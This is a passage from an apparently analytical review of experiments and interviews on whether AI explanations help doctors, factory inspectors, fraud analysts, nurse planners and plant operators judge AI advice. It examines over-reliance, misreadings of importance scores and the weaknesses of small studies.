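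The same difference partly explains a remark by Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the study's senior researchers, who told Zewe that wrong advice hurts lay people more than right advice helps them. Someone who is already right 70% of the time can gain at most 30 percentage points from right advice but can lose up to 70 from wrong advice.

Xu and colleagues had a sensible reason for using two tasks. Lay people cannot be expected to choose among hundreds of skin diseases, but they do photograph a mole and ask a search engine whether it's cancer. Primary care physicians get photographs of unexplained rashes from patients. The researchers acknowledge that the two tasks' results are not directly comparable, and they recruited the medical students to provide a fairer test.

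The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did. Xu and colleagues counted participants as deferential if they were wrong on every image the AI was wrong on. After adjusting for knowledge of skin disease and other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). It was also 7.3 percentage points lower among people who knew more about skin disease.

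This supports the idea that expertise protects, but the definition of deference mixes up reliance with ability. A lay person who ignores the AI and is right on 70% of images has a 9% chance (0.3 × 0.3) of being wrong on both images the AI got wrong. For a physician who ignores the AI and is right 11.5% of the time, the chance is 78% (0.885 × 0.885), so most such physicians would count as deferential without having looked at the advice. Less able students would count as deferential more often for the same reason. In every group, the deferential participants were the ones who had done worst by themselves. Xu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the people most in need of help are the easiest to mislead, but the definition alone would lead us to expect the same pattern.

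Columbia DBMI reports that resistance rose directly with clinical experience, but in the study's estimates, the share of participants who deferred to the AI did not fall steadily with years of practice. Knowledge of skin disease seems to have mattered at least as much as experience.

The evidence that order matters is also weaker than the headlines suggest. When the AI's diagnosis came first, the share of deferential participants was 8.4 percentage points higher on average among lay people and 19 points higher among physicians given text. Neither increase was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for other differences between participants. Final accuracy was about the same in both orders. These results are consistent with the advice to decide before looking at the AI's answer, but they don't establish that it works. Later trials test the advice more directly.

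### Specialists reading images in their own field

Dermatologists are a better test of expertise than primary care physicians, because they know enough to check a diagnosis of melanoma. Chanda and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, gave dermatologists explanations in their own terms, and the system's reasons for calling a spot a melanoma or a mole matched theirs well. Compared with the same kind of advice without reasons, the explanations significantly increased dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system. The explanations did not significantly change accuracy, as Xu and colleagues note, so the higher confidence is not obviously an improvement.

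A follow-up study with eye tracking, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda and colleagues, 2025), did find a gain. The 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with plain AI advice and 82.7% with explanations. The score is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles that they classified correctly. The difference is statistically significant but small. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

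Nicolson and colleagues found the same kind of split in their foetal-age study. Some of the ten sonographers were more accurate with explanations than with the model's predictions alone, and others were less accurate. All ten shared a profession and saw the same explanations, so profession is a poor predictor of who will benefit. With only ten participants, the study could not reliably identify what distinguished the two groups.

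Text has also worked well for some specialists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues report the full results of the 2026 radiology experiment mentioned in the previous section. In the experiment, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short clinical description and at least one scan. One group worked alone, and three had help from GPT-4 in different formats. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked alone, 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw a list of alternatives, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

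This looks like the opposite of the result for Xu's physicians, but part of the advantage may come from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its diagnoses, and it was right in 16 of the 20 cases, compared with 15 in the short format. A radiologist who copied its answers would therefore have scored 5 percentage points higher with step-by-step reasoning. After Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics, the advantage over the short format was no longer significant at the 5% level.

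The remaining difference, if it is real, could come from how easily the reader can check the text. Spitzer's radiologists had a clinical history and a scan in their own speciality, and the model's reasoning referred to both. They could see whether the scan showed the liver masses the text mentioned, and they knew which cancers spread to the liver. Xu's physicians had a photograph and no history, and most could not identify the disease. Telling readers that a rash has a raised border doesn't help them much if they don't know which rashes have one.

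Both experiments used models that are now old. GPT-4V dates from 2023, and the models available in late 2026 are far more capable. A newer model might detect a wrong diagnosis and flag it, if the system allowed that. If its only task were to justify another model's diagnosis, as in Xu's study, its better writing would probably make a wrong diagnosis more persuasive.

Explanations can also mislead specialists. In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster and colleagues (2024) showed chest X-rays with AI advice to 220 physicians, including 132 radiologists. Some saw a local explanation, a box around the suspected abnormality, and others saw a global one, which compared the image with examples from earlier cases. When the advice was right, physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with the box and 85.3% with the comparison. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 23.6% and 26.1%, though some of those X-rays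 may have been difficult in any case. Both radiologists and other physicians were quicker to trust advice with a box, whether or not the advice was right.

A box shows the doctor where to look, as the annotations on head scans did in the study by Gaube and colleagues, but it evidently doesn't ensure that the doctor looks critically. An explanation that is easy to check is therefore probably not enough to keep specialists from being misled.

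Together with the mammogram and intensive care experiments in the previous section, these results suggest that knowledge reduces the influence of bad advice without removing it, and that the reduction depends on whether the reader can judge the case at hand. In a stronger test, lay people, students, general practitioners and dermatologists would judge the same photographs, chosen to be easy enough that every group is right fairly often unaided. Researchers would then count how many correct first answers each group gives up after wrong advice. Xu's study did this only for physicians and students, and both groups had low accuracy on the task before receiving advice.

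### What doctors and patients prefer

*Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used clinical scenarios to compare physicians with people standing in for patients. Both groups valued explanations that gave causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations.

Patients like counterfactual explanations most because they want to know what to do, and "with lower blood pressure, your risk would have been rated as normal" sounds like an answer. But such a change can lower the model's estimate without helping the patient. A doctor might know when this is the case, but a patient usually won't, so patients are probably also the most likely to misread these explanations as treatment advice.

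Preferences were also a poor guide in Kayser's experiment. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025) uses the term "white box paradox" for the unwarranted trust that a persuasive explanation can create, even when the advice is wrong.

A correct explanation can show a trainee which signs to look for, but trainees can't yet tell a correct explanation from one that is plausible but wrong. Xu told Columbia DBMI that, for a less experienced user, the explanation "may become part of the evidence that convinces them". Hospital staff often assume that beginners need explanations most, and a senior nurse interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026) said that junior staff who are still learning need them more than senior people do. But a hospital that gave text explanations only to its junior staff would be giving them to the people least able to notice when the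 text supported a mistake.

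## Experiments in factories, fraud detection and staff scheduling

Outside medicine, the clearest success for AI explanations comes from a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, where workers inspected images of circuit boards with an AI's help. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports that heatmaps raised the workers' accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0). Professional fraud analysts and hospital shift planners gained nothing measurable from the explanations they received. The factory workers may have benefited more because they could see for themselves whether the AI was right.

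### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

The factory experiment, run in 2021, included everyone available on one shift. Of the 56 workers who took part, six ran out of time and the researchers excluded two who had approved every board. The remaining 48 had an average of 13.8 years' experience. Each had up to 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 boards, 28 of which had missing, wrong or faulty components. Next to each board, the worker saw a picture of a faultless one and the AI's quality score from 0 to 100. The researchers told workers that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could make mistakes, but not how accurate it was. They randomly chose which workers also saw a heatmap.

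These heatmaps marked where a board differed from a faultless one, so they came close to showing the suspected defect. A Grad-CAM overlay on an X-ray, by contrast, may highlight anything that influenced the model.

The researchers repeated the design in 2024 with 113 US radiologists, who looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one lesion. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the share of good boards approved and the share of defective boards rejected, or the equivalent for X-rays. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because a worker who approved every board would be right 86% of the time.

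| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The AI made very few mistakes for workers to overrule. By itself, it found 92.9% of the defective boards and had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%, which works out at two missed defects and three false alarms. On average, workers with heatmaps overruled 4.8 of these five mistakes, and workers without them overruled 4.3. The difference was much larger for the 195 correct predictions, of which workers with heatmaps rejected about three and workers without them about 13.

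The heatmaps therefore helped mainly by reducing underreliance. Workers who saw only a score did worse than the AI would have done alone, perhaps because the score didn't show them where to look for a small fault. The heatmaps didn't slow workers down; both groups took about five seconds per board.

Among the radiologists, heatmaps increased agreement with the AI whether it was right or wrong. The AI again made five mistakes, this time on 50 images. Radiologists with heatmaps rejected about eight of its 45 correct predictions, compared with 12 for those without, but they also rejected slightly fewer of its mistakes. Overall, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 4.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3), entirely by reducing false alarms.

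This is a better result than that of Jabbour and colleagues, who found that heatmaps from a sound model added only 1.5 points to clinicians' accuracy. Senoner and colleagues suggest that those clinicians trusted the AI less because they also saw heatmaps from biased models. That may be right, but the studies also differed in their participants and tasks.

### Fraud analysts and the price of a mistake

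Online shops leave most decisions about card payments to software. At the large retailer in two studies of fraud detection, a model gives each purchase a risk score from 0 to 1,000. The system approves purchases below 500 and rejects those above 617. Human analysts review the rest, so they mostly see purchases that the model can't clearly classify.

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations helped three of these analysts. Most of the researchers worked at Feedzai, which makes fraud detection software. The analysts first judged real past purchases from the transaction data alone, which included addresses, items and the card's history. They then judged others with the data and the model's score, and finally with the data, the score and an explanation. The explanation listed the six inputs that had most influenced the score, coloured red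 if they raised the risk and green if they lowered it. SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter, a method for models made of decision trees, each supplied the explanations for 300 purchases.

Analysts were right 62% of the time with the data alone, 51% with the score, and between 57% and 60% with explanations. Half of the purchases in the sample were fraudulent, so guessing at random would have been right 50% of the time. The differences between each type of explanation and the score alone could have been due to chance, so these results don't establish that explanations restored any of the accuracy apparently lost with the score.

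The lists were also inconsistent. SHAP and TreeInterpreter agreed on only 53% of the inputs they listed. LIME used just 34 of the 111 available inputs, and one of them appeared in about 90% of its explanations, so an analyst couldn't learn much from it about a particular purchase.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, repeated the experiment with the same three analysts, using purchases that each had not seen before. This time 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, the real rate among those that analysts review. Analysts could also pass a suspicious purchase to a senior colleague, as they do at work. The experiment used 500 purchases for each condition and added two kinds of sham explanation. One listed inputs at random, and the other listed irrelevant ones, such as the last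 two digits of an internet address.

They also replaced accuracy with a measure of lost money, percent dollar regret. With the researchers' estimates of the costs, it is

Regret = (0.8 × value of good purchases blocked + 3 × value of frauds approved) / (4 × value of all good purchases)

The 0.8 is the sum of two losses. Half of the customers whose purchase the shop blocks don't try again with another card, which costs the shop an average of 0.5 times the purchase's value. One in ten never comes back, and since a customer's future purchases are worth about three times the present one, that costs another 0.3. Approving a fraudulent purchase costs three times its value, because the shop loses the goods, pays a surcharge, attracts more fraud and risks penalties from card companies. The 4 in the denominator is the value of a good purchase (1) plus that of the customer's future purchases (3).

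Suppose 100 purchases cost $100 each and 15 of them are fraudulent. An analyst who blocks ten good purchases and approves seven frauds is right 83% of the time and has a regret of 8.5%. An analyst who blocks five good purchases and approves nine frauds is right 86% of the time but costs the shop more, with a regret of 9.1%.

| What the analysts saw | Regret | Average time (seconds) | Accuracy | Passed to a senior |
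|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% | 2.2% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% | 2.6% |
| With random inputs | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant inputs | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% | 1.6% |

The score cut the average time by about 28 seconds without a significant change in regret. The researchers added ten minutes for each purchase passed to a senior colleague, so having fewer of these referrals accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds.

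Analysts were significantly slower with SHAP and TreeInterpreter than with the score alone, losing part of the time the score had saved. No type of explanation significantly improved regret or accuracy, and the sham explanations did about as well as the real ones. LIME had the highest accuracy and also the highest regret, although its differences from the score alone could be due to chance.

The analysts noticed that the sham explanations were poor, and felt less confident when they saw them. Real explanations made them more confident. They were sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME, compared with 24% with the score alone, but this confidence didn't improve their decisions.

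### Why the two fraud studies disagree

The share of fraud in the sample explains part of the difference. In the study by Jesus and colleagues, analysts with SHAP caught 31% of the frauds and blocked 12% of the good purchases. At those rates, an analyst is right about 60% of the time when half the purchases are fraudulent, and about 79% of the time when 15% are, which is the real fraud rate. Analysts with the data alone would have been right 77% of the time at the real rate, so analysts with SHAP would have done better than those without it, not worse.

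This calculation assumes that people behave the same way at both fraud rates, which is doubtful. The analysts were used to seeing mostly good purchases, so they probably approved too many purchases in a sample that was half fraud.

The fraud rate doesn't explain why the score lowered accuracy in one study and raised it in the other. Even at a fraud rate of 15%, the score would have had the lowest accuracy in the earlier experiment. With only three analysts, a change in one person's habits can greatly affect the average. Both studies also presented the conditions in a fixed order, so practice could have made the analysts faster by the time they saw the score.

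Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the gain from explanations in the earlier study by Jesus and colleagues as statistically significant, but that study found no significant difference between explanations and the score alone. The two studies therefore disagree more about the score than about explanations. Neither provides good evidence that listing a model's most influential inputs helps a fraud analyst.

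The later study better indicates what a retailer could expect, because it used the real fraud rate and counted the cost of each mistake. But the analysts had little time with each type of explanation and got no feedback on their decisions. In their normal work they regularly learn which purchases they misjudged, and with that feedback they might have learned when an explanation was useful.

### Shift plans for hospital nurses

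An explanation can also change where people look without changing what they decide. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom were ward managers or their assistants. A program suggested six changes to a shift plan, such as giving a nurse a day off when a shift had too many staff. Participants accepted or declined each change while eye-tracking glasses recorded where they looked. Everyone did the task both with and without short text explanations, such as "reduction of overstaffing".

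Participants accepted an average of 4.50 of the six suggestions with explanations and 4.44 without. Their confidence was also almost the same, at 5.75 and 5.69 on a seven-point scale. But with explanations, the median share of viewing time spent on the suggestions rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, while the share spent on the shift plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%.

Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that reading the explanation took the place of checking the plan, and that the explanation served mainly as reassurance. This is plausible but not certain, because any added text takes time to read and so raises the share of attention on that part of the screen. The average time on the plan fell from 124 to 104 seconds, but the researchers found no reliable change in absolute viewing times. The study also didn't classify suggestions as right or wrong, so it can't show whether looking less at the plan led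 to worse decisions.

Participants mostly liked the explanations. Of 49 comments about explanations of the AI's output, 32 were positive and four were negative. Three people had not noticed the explanations of the suggestions.

The experiment also included forecasts of how much care patients would need. Some versions of the chart had a shaded band around the forecast, which was wider when the forecast was less certain. When the researchers asked which days were the most or least uncertain, many participants looked at the band's highest or lowest point instead of its width, even after reading a note on how to interpret it. Participants' confidence in their decisions was 5.0 out of 7 without the band and 3.9 with it. Lower confidence could be appropriate when a forecast is uncertain, but not if people have misread which days are uncertain.

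A scheduling system at a hospital in Taiwan had much better results, but they can't be attributed to its explanations because no group used the AI without them. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* (Shia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared six months of manual scheduling with six months of AI scheduling for 156 nurses. The time needed to make a monthly schedule fell from 32 hours to six, and nurses' satisfaction rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5. The system showed nurses SHAP explanations of its workload predictions, and just over half looked at these regularly. Those who did were more satisfied, but satisfied nurses may have been more inclined to explore the system.

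### Can the user check the answer?

These results roughly fit the hypothesis that Fok and Weld illustrated with their maze, that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it helps the user check the answer. Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation made checking possible. In the five cases where it did, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the combination did not beat both. It did in the remaining three, but so did the combination when people saw only the AI's advice and its confidence.

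The pattern is striking, but it rests on published results and on Fok and Weld's own judgement of which explanations allowed checking. The same form of explanation can allow checking in one task but not in another. For example, a reader can confirm where Einstein was born from a highlighted sentence in a trusted source, but can't confirm that a film review is favourable from highlighted praise, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

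The Siemens experiment appeared after their paper, so it is a fairer test. A worker who sees a mark on a board can compare that spot with the picture of a faultless board and find that a component is missing, which takes seconds and little expertise. In a repeat with online recruits who had no factory experience, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, almost as much as among the Siemens workers. Like the annotations on head scans, however, a heatmap helps little when the AI misses a defect.

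Radiologists can also look at a marked spot, but they have no picture of the same patient's healthy lungs to compare it with, and deciding whether a faint shadow is a lesion takes judgement. If the hypothesis is right, heatmaps should help radiologists less than factory workers. Their measured gain was smaller, but the confidence intervals overlap so much that the true gains could be equal.

Fraud analysts are in an even weaker position. If an explanation lists a new delivery address as a reason for suspicion, the analyst can confirm that the address is new, but honest customers also send presents and move house. The information on the screen is often not enough to determine whether the purchase is fraudulent, so senior analysts sometimes phone the customer. In interviews after the second fraud study, the analysts asked for explanations that they could easily check against other data or their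 team's usual practice.

The nurse scheduling study fits less well. Planners told that a change reduces overstaffing can check this in the plan, which shows the number of staff on each shift. Yet explanations did not change how many suggestions planners accepted, and they seem to have drawn attention away from the plan. Users may therefore need a reason to check an answer as well as the ability to do so. The explanation also left out much of what planners care about. Several participants wanted the system to consider colleagues' wishes, which the number of staff on a shift does not show.

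Another explanation of the Siemens result may be that the heatmaps simply persuaded workers to follow a very accurate AI. It was right on 195 of the 200 boards, so a worker who always followed it would have reached a balanced accuracy of 95.6%, well above the 88.6% achieved by workers who saw only the score. Fok and Weld themselves warn that explanations can raise performance through persuasion when the AI is better than the person. The radiologists' results look like persuasion, because heatmaps made them accept more of the AI's right predictions and more of its wrong ones.

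The factory workers overruled more of the model's mistakes with heatmaps than without, which wouldn't happen if heatmaps only persuaded them to follow the model. But that evidence comes from five boards. Persuasion also doesn't explain the fraud results very well, since the analysts became more confident without getting better results from following the model. However, the model's predictions were uncertain for most of the purchases they saw, so they had much less to gain by following it than the Siemens workers did.

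### Few experiments and few participants

Checking seems the better of the two explanations, but there is little evidence for it outside medicine. The Siemens experiment, the two fraud studies and the nurse scheduling experiment involved 67 people in total, because both fraud studies used the same three analysts. The researchers could hardly have recruited more people at those sites, because Siemens had no more than 56 workers on a shift and the partner organisation had only three fraud analysts.

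Apak (2026) reports an even smaller factory experiment in *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload*. Three press operators at a car-industry plant responded to four simulated faults, once with plain warnings and once with explanations. Apak reports steadier trust and better situational awareness with explanations, but gives no scores for either version. The version with explanations also recommended what to do about each fault, which could have helped the operators even if they ignored the explanations.

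Much of the other research on industrial inspection doesn't test users. According to *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), most papers in the field show heatmaps that appear to highlight the right region, but don't test whether the highlighted pixels affect the model's prediction. A factory can't tell from these heatmaps whether its inspectors will find more defects. Interviews with operators in the next section show how differently people on site may read them.

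A larger version of the Siemens experiment could test whether heatmaps help workers check the AI's decisions or just persuade workers to accept them. It would need many more AI mistakes and a group of workers who saw sham heatmaps marking random parts of the board, like the sham explanations in the second fraud study. If this group followed the AI as readily as workers who saw real heatmaps, persuasion would be the better explanation.

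## Observations and interviews in control rooms, plants and hospitals

A fraud analyst who approves a fraudulent purchase may have misread the explanation, ignored it or never noticed it. Experiments that record only the decision don't show which happened. Researchers can learn more by sitting with users and asking them to say aloud what they think the screen means. They can usually do this with only a dozen or so people, enough to discover a misreading but not to measure how common or harmful it is.

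### Five misreadings of one dashboard

The engineering company ABB and its partners used this method with control room operators at a copper mine and a pulp mill in Sweden. *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues, 2024) describes how 14 operators read a dashboard that forecast the state of their process. Eight worked in flotation, which uses air bubbles to lift copper minerals out of a mixture of ground ore and water, and their model forecast the copper concentration. The other six ran a digester, which cooks wood into pulp. Their model forecast the pulp's Kappa value, which indicates how much lignin, the natural glue in wood, remains after cooking.

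Besides the forecast, the dashboard showed how accurate earlier forecasts had been, how important each sensor was to the model, and each sensor's recent readings. None of the operators had seen it before. The researchers asked them to describe each part in their own words, which brought out five misunderstandings:

| What the dashboard showed | How operators took it | Probable source |
|---|---|---|
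| A high importance score for a sensor | Whatever the sensor measures will cause the forecast change | Operators think of the plant as a set of causes and effects |
| Past Kappa as an important input (pulp mill only) | Puzzling: why would Kappa matter for forecasting Kappa? | The same causal reading |
| Bands showing the accuracy of past forecasts | Limits within which to keep the process | An operator's job is to keep such values within a range |
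| A model that forecasts | A model that also adjusts the process to improve results | Other software in the plant does adjust valves and doses |
| The day of the month as an input (mine only) | Meaningless | Operators never use this variable in their work |

The puzzle about Kappa shows how a correct explanation can confuse a sensible reader. Past Kappa reasonably scored high because, in a slow process, the latest value often predicts the next one well, just as today's temperature helps to forecast tomorrow's. But an operator who took importance to mean cause had good reason to be baffled, because Kappa doesn't cause itself. The operators couldn't have learned from the dashboard that an importance score can't identify a cause, for the reasons given in an earlier section.

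Mistaking the accuracy bands for operating limits could affect the product. If, to use invented numbers, the mill wants a Kappa between 27 and 32 and the band runs from 25 to 35, an operator who makes this mistake would not correct a Kappa of 34. Less accurate models have wider bands, so they would seem to permit more variation. Even after the researchers corrected the mistake, operators generally did not use the bands to judge how far to trust a forecast.

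Most participants thought the model controlled the process by adjusting important inputs itself, and a few thought it could change the dose of chemicals at the mine or the cooking conditions at the mill. An operator who believes the model is already correcting a problem has a reason to wait before stepping in. Zhang and colleagues also worry that operators might be afraid to give the system feedback in case this disturbed the plant.

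The paper uses only words such as "most" and "a few" for the number of operators who made each mistake, so the mistakes can't be ranked by frequency. For safety reasons, the sessions took place outside the control room on a separate system. Nobody knows whether these misreadings would persist after a few weeks of use or lead operators to make a wrong adjustment.

### Predicting the plant instead of the model

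The researchers also covered a new forecast with a piece of paper and asked the operators to predict it from the explanations. *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models* (Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that only four operators used the explanations. The others made their prediction from the sensors they watch every day. The group sizes for this task add up to 13 and don't match those given elsewhere in the paper, but either way most operators didn't use the explanations.

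In a common test of understanding, users predict a model's output. If the model is accurate, an experienced operator can pass by predicting what the plant will do, without understanding the model. Brorsson and colleagues recommend including forecasts that turned out wrong, because in those cases a person who knows only the process would give a different answer from the model.

All eight flotation operators struggled to find the information they needed during this task. Several follow-up questions revealed that the dashboard lacked sensors they normally rely on. The operators found this gap because they already knew what to look for. An importance chart ranks only the inputs a model has, so it doesn't show that the model lacks an input an expert would consider essential.

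The importance scores had one practical use, which was to help operators choose which sensors to open first. Some operators understood the scores but disagreed with the model's priorities.

Before designing a new version, the project team watched and interviewed ten operators at two pulp mills during their shifts. Zhang, Methnani and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries*, describe how these operators investigate a problem. They plot several related variables on one graph and look back up to eight hours for something unusual. If they can't find the cause that way, they search weeks, months or even a year back for a similar situation and see what worked then.

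The new dashboard imitated this habit. Users could set a target range for Kappa, and the dashboard then showed the importance scores alongside five similar past situations in which Kappa stayed within that range. Five operators tried it in February 2024. Four said the scores and past cases together best helped them understand the model's forecasts, and three said the past cases alone best helped them find an adjustment. Nearly all used the panel for comparing past and present readings heavily, but they wanted more context to judge how similar a past case was.

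Five people's opinions of a prototype are weak evidence, and this prototype also mislabelled some sensor data. Operators who are shown past cases can still mistake a correlation for a cause. The cases show that a certain reading was lower when Kappa was good, but not that lowering it would improve Kappa. An operator who remembers what the crew changed that day can often work out the cause, but a new operator can't.

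### Four engineers at a chip manufacturer

For *Explainability Requirements for Industry 5.0*, Mević and Krivić (2026) interviewed four engineers at the semiconductor company Infineon for about 15 minutes each. These engineers may come to use models that estimate properties such as the thickness of a thin film from a machine's sensor data, so that no one has to measure them.

Two of the engineers keep production running from day to day. They wanted an explanation to show what had gone wrong and where to look, and they wanted the system to account for maintenance and product changes. The other two develop new processes. They cared more about how confident the model was, whether it would work under unusual conditions, and how changing a parameter would affect the product.

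Mević and Krivić conclude that attribution methods such as SHAP don't provide what these engineers need, partly because none of them asked for attribution scores. This argument is weak because people rarely ask for a kind of chart they have never had to use. AI played almost no part in the engineers' daily work, and the list of interview questions doesn't include an explanation for them to look at. One of the questions was whether they would like to know how AI systems make decisions, and almost anyone would probably say yes to that.

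The difference between the two roles is plausible, but it is based on interviews with only two people in each. It could equally reflect their education, which ranged from high school to a doctorate, or their time at the company, which ranged from 1.5 to 25 years. The interviews are useful for choosing questions for a larger study, but on their own they can't establish what process engineers in general need, let alone that an explanation designed for their role would improve their decisions.

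### Explanations that doctors ask for and cannot use

Clinicians may also ask for an explanation that turns out to be useless to them. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers interviewed 13 clinicians in Austria, Germany and Italy about a planned tool that would use PET/CT scans of patients with lung cancer to detect the early stages of cachexia, a dangerous wasting of muscle and often fat. Seven considered an explanation of the tool's results essential, and four thought it would be nice to have. When asked what kind of explanation they wanted, the clinicians most often said the features behind the result.

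The researchers then showed them exactly that, as SHAP scores for an imaginary patient. The features were measurements of muscles, fat and organs such as the pancreas, taken from the scan. Seven clinicians said they were familiar with all of them, but further questions revealed that some knew little more than the names. Ten said they could not use the explanation to judge whether the result was valid. Only two said they could, both specialists in nuclear medicine, who interpret such scans.

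Several clinicians wanted the explanation so that they could tell patients why they needed treatment, which was one of its main purposes. But the oncologists and palliative care doctors who meet the patients couldn't use the scores, and the specialists who could use them don't normally meet the patients. The specialists could pass the explanation on in their reports, but one of them expected colleagues to read only the conclusion.

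The study may even make the explanation look better than it was, because nobody checked whether the two specialists could recognise a wrong result. It covers one tool and one kind of explanation, so it doesn't show that SHAP is generally useless to doctors.

*Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) describes a study in which 15 German professionals, 12 of them cardiologists, looked at three explanations of the same prediction. The system used seven blood values to estimate the risk that a patient's heart failure would soon get much worse. After a short introduction to each explanation, 12 of the 15 participants ranked the SHAP chart first, ahead of a table of counterfactual scenarios and a simple rule based on two of the values.

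Familiarity probably explains much of the difference. Cardiologists interpret these seven blood values routinely, while few oncologists think about the size of a patient's gluteus muscle. A SHAP chart can be easy to read when the reader already knows what its labels mean. The introduction also helped, since several participants didn't understand the axis or units until an interviewer explained them.

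However, participants liked the chart partly because it agreed with them. One cardiologist noted that it put NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, at the top, as the cardiologist would have guessed. Such agreement makes an explanation plausible, and earlier experiments showed that plausible explanations can make wrong advice more persuasive. Haas and colleagues asked for opinions on a single patient and did not test whether anyone could detect a wrong prediction.

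### The causal misreading in medicine

The counterfactual table in the same study caused more trouble. It listed three independent scenarios in which different blood values would have lowered the predicted risk. Six of the 15 participants at first took them for measurements of the same patient at successive times. The researchers recruited participants through professional networks and referrals, and even in a random sample of 15 heart specialists, six misreadings would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 16% and 68%.

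Participants also disagreed about what the table meant for treatment. One cardiologist said that it showed "which therapeutic paths we should pursue". Another warned that a scenario with more haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, might wrongly prompt someone to give a transfusion. The same cardiologist pointed out that a sodium level in the table would be incompatible with life.

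The cardiologist who saw treatment options in the table made much the same inference as the operators who mistook importance for cause. A transfusion might lower the model's estimate without helping the patient, because it may not treat whatever is causing the low haemoglobin. A reader can tell that something is wrong with a scenario that includes an impossible sodium level, but has no such clue when the scenario changes haemoglobin to a realistic level.

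Clinicians at University Hospital Zurich raised the same kind of question while helping to design a warning system for a neurological intensive care unit. The system predicted delayed cerebral ischaemia, a shortage of blood in part of the brain that can follow a burst aneurysm. *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians' needs and developers' goals* (Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues, 2023) examines how the clinicians and developers thought about explanations during this work.

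The developers believed that clinicians had to understand what the model was doing, so they displayed a coloured chart of Shapley values that showed how much each laboratory result contributed to the risk at each moment. One senior doctor did not find it useful and said, "I am not a mathematician". The doctor wanted to know what the team had done on a day when the predicted risk was high, whether the patient had gone on to develop the condition, and whether the risk would fall after a dose of mannitol, a drug that lowers pressure inside the skull.

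The chart did not contain the answer to any of these questions, and the model could not be used to answer the one about mannitol because it had learned only correlations. Bienefeld and colleagues considered letting clinicians enter different values and watch the predicted risk change. They warn that this could mislead clinicians, since lowering a patient's creatinine on the screen might lower the score without lowering the real risk.

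### What counts as a good reason

The Zurich developers and clinicians also disagreed about which reasons to believe. The developers trusted the data and hoped the model would reveal unknown patterns, while the clinicians trusted established medical knowledge and their own examinations of patients. For example, a patient who can no longer move an arm may be in serious danger, but the model had no information about arm movement.

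When the chart attributed a high risk to white blood cells, one junior doctor wondered whether this was just a random correlation. The doubt was reasonable, because the developers had trained the model on only 143 patients and its AUC was about 0.75. This means that if you compare a patient who develops the condition with one who doesn't, the model has about a 75% chance of giving the first a higher risk, compared with 50% for guessing. Another doctor pointed out that the model might instead have found a useful new marker. The Shapley values can't distinguish between these possibilities, because they would look the same in either case.

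When clinicians judge a model by whether its reasons are familiar, they avoid spurious patterns but also miss new knowledge. Bienefeld and colleagues cite a study of a sepsis warning system in which alerts had to be delayed until symptoms appeared, because clinicians trusted the system only then. The delay loses part of the benefit of an early warning.

Of the study's 112 participants, 95 answered a survey about the planned system. The contrast between developers and clinicians comes from 11 interviews and a focus group of six people, all at one hospital, and the design team included only four developers. Mingels and Penders (2026) found a similar contrast when they reanalysed later interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance measures, while the clinicians asked mainly for guidance on using the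 output and acting on it within their existing work. What the clinicians needed varied with their role and the clinical situation.

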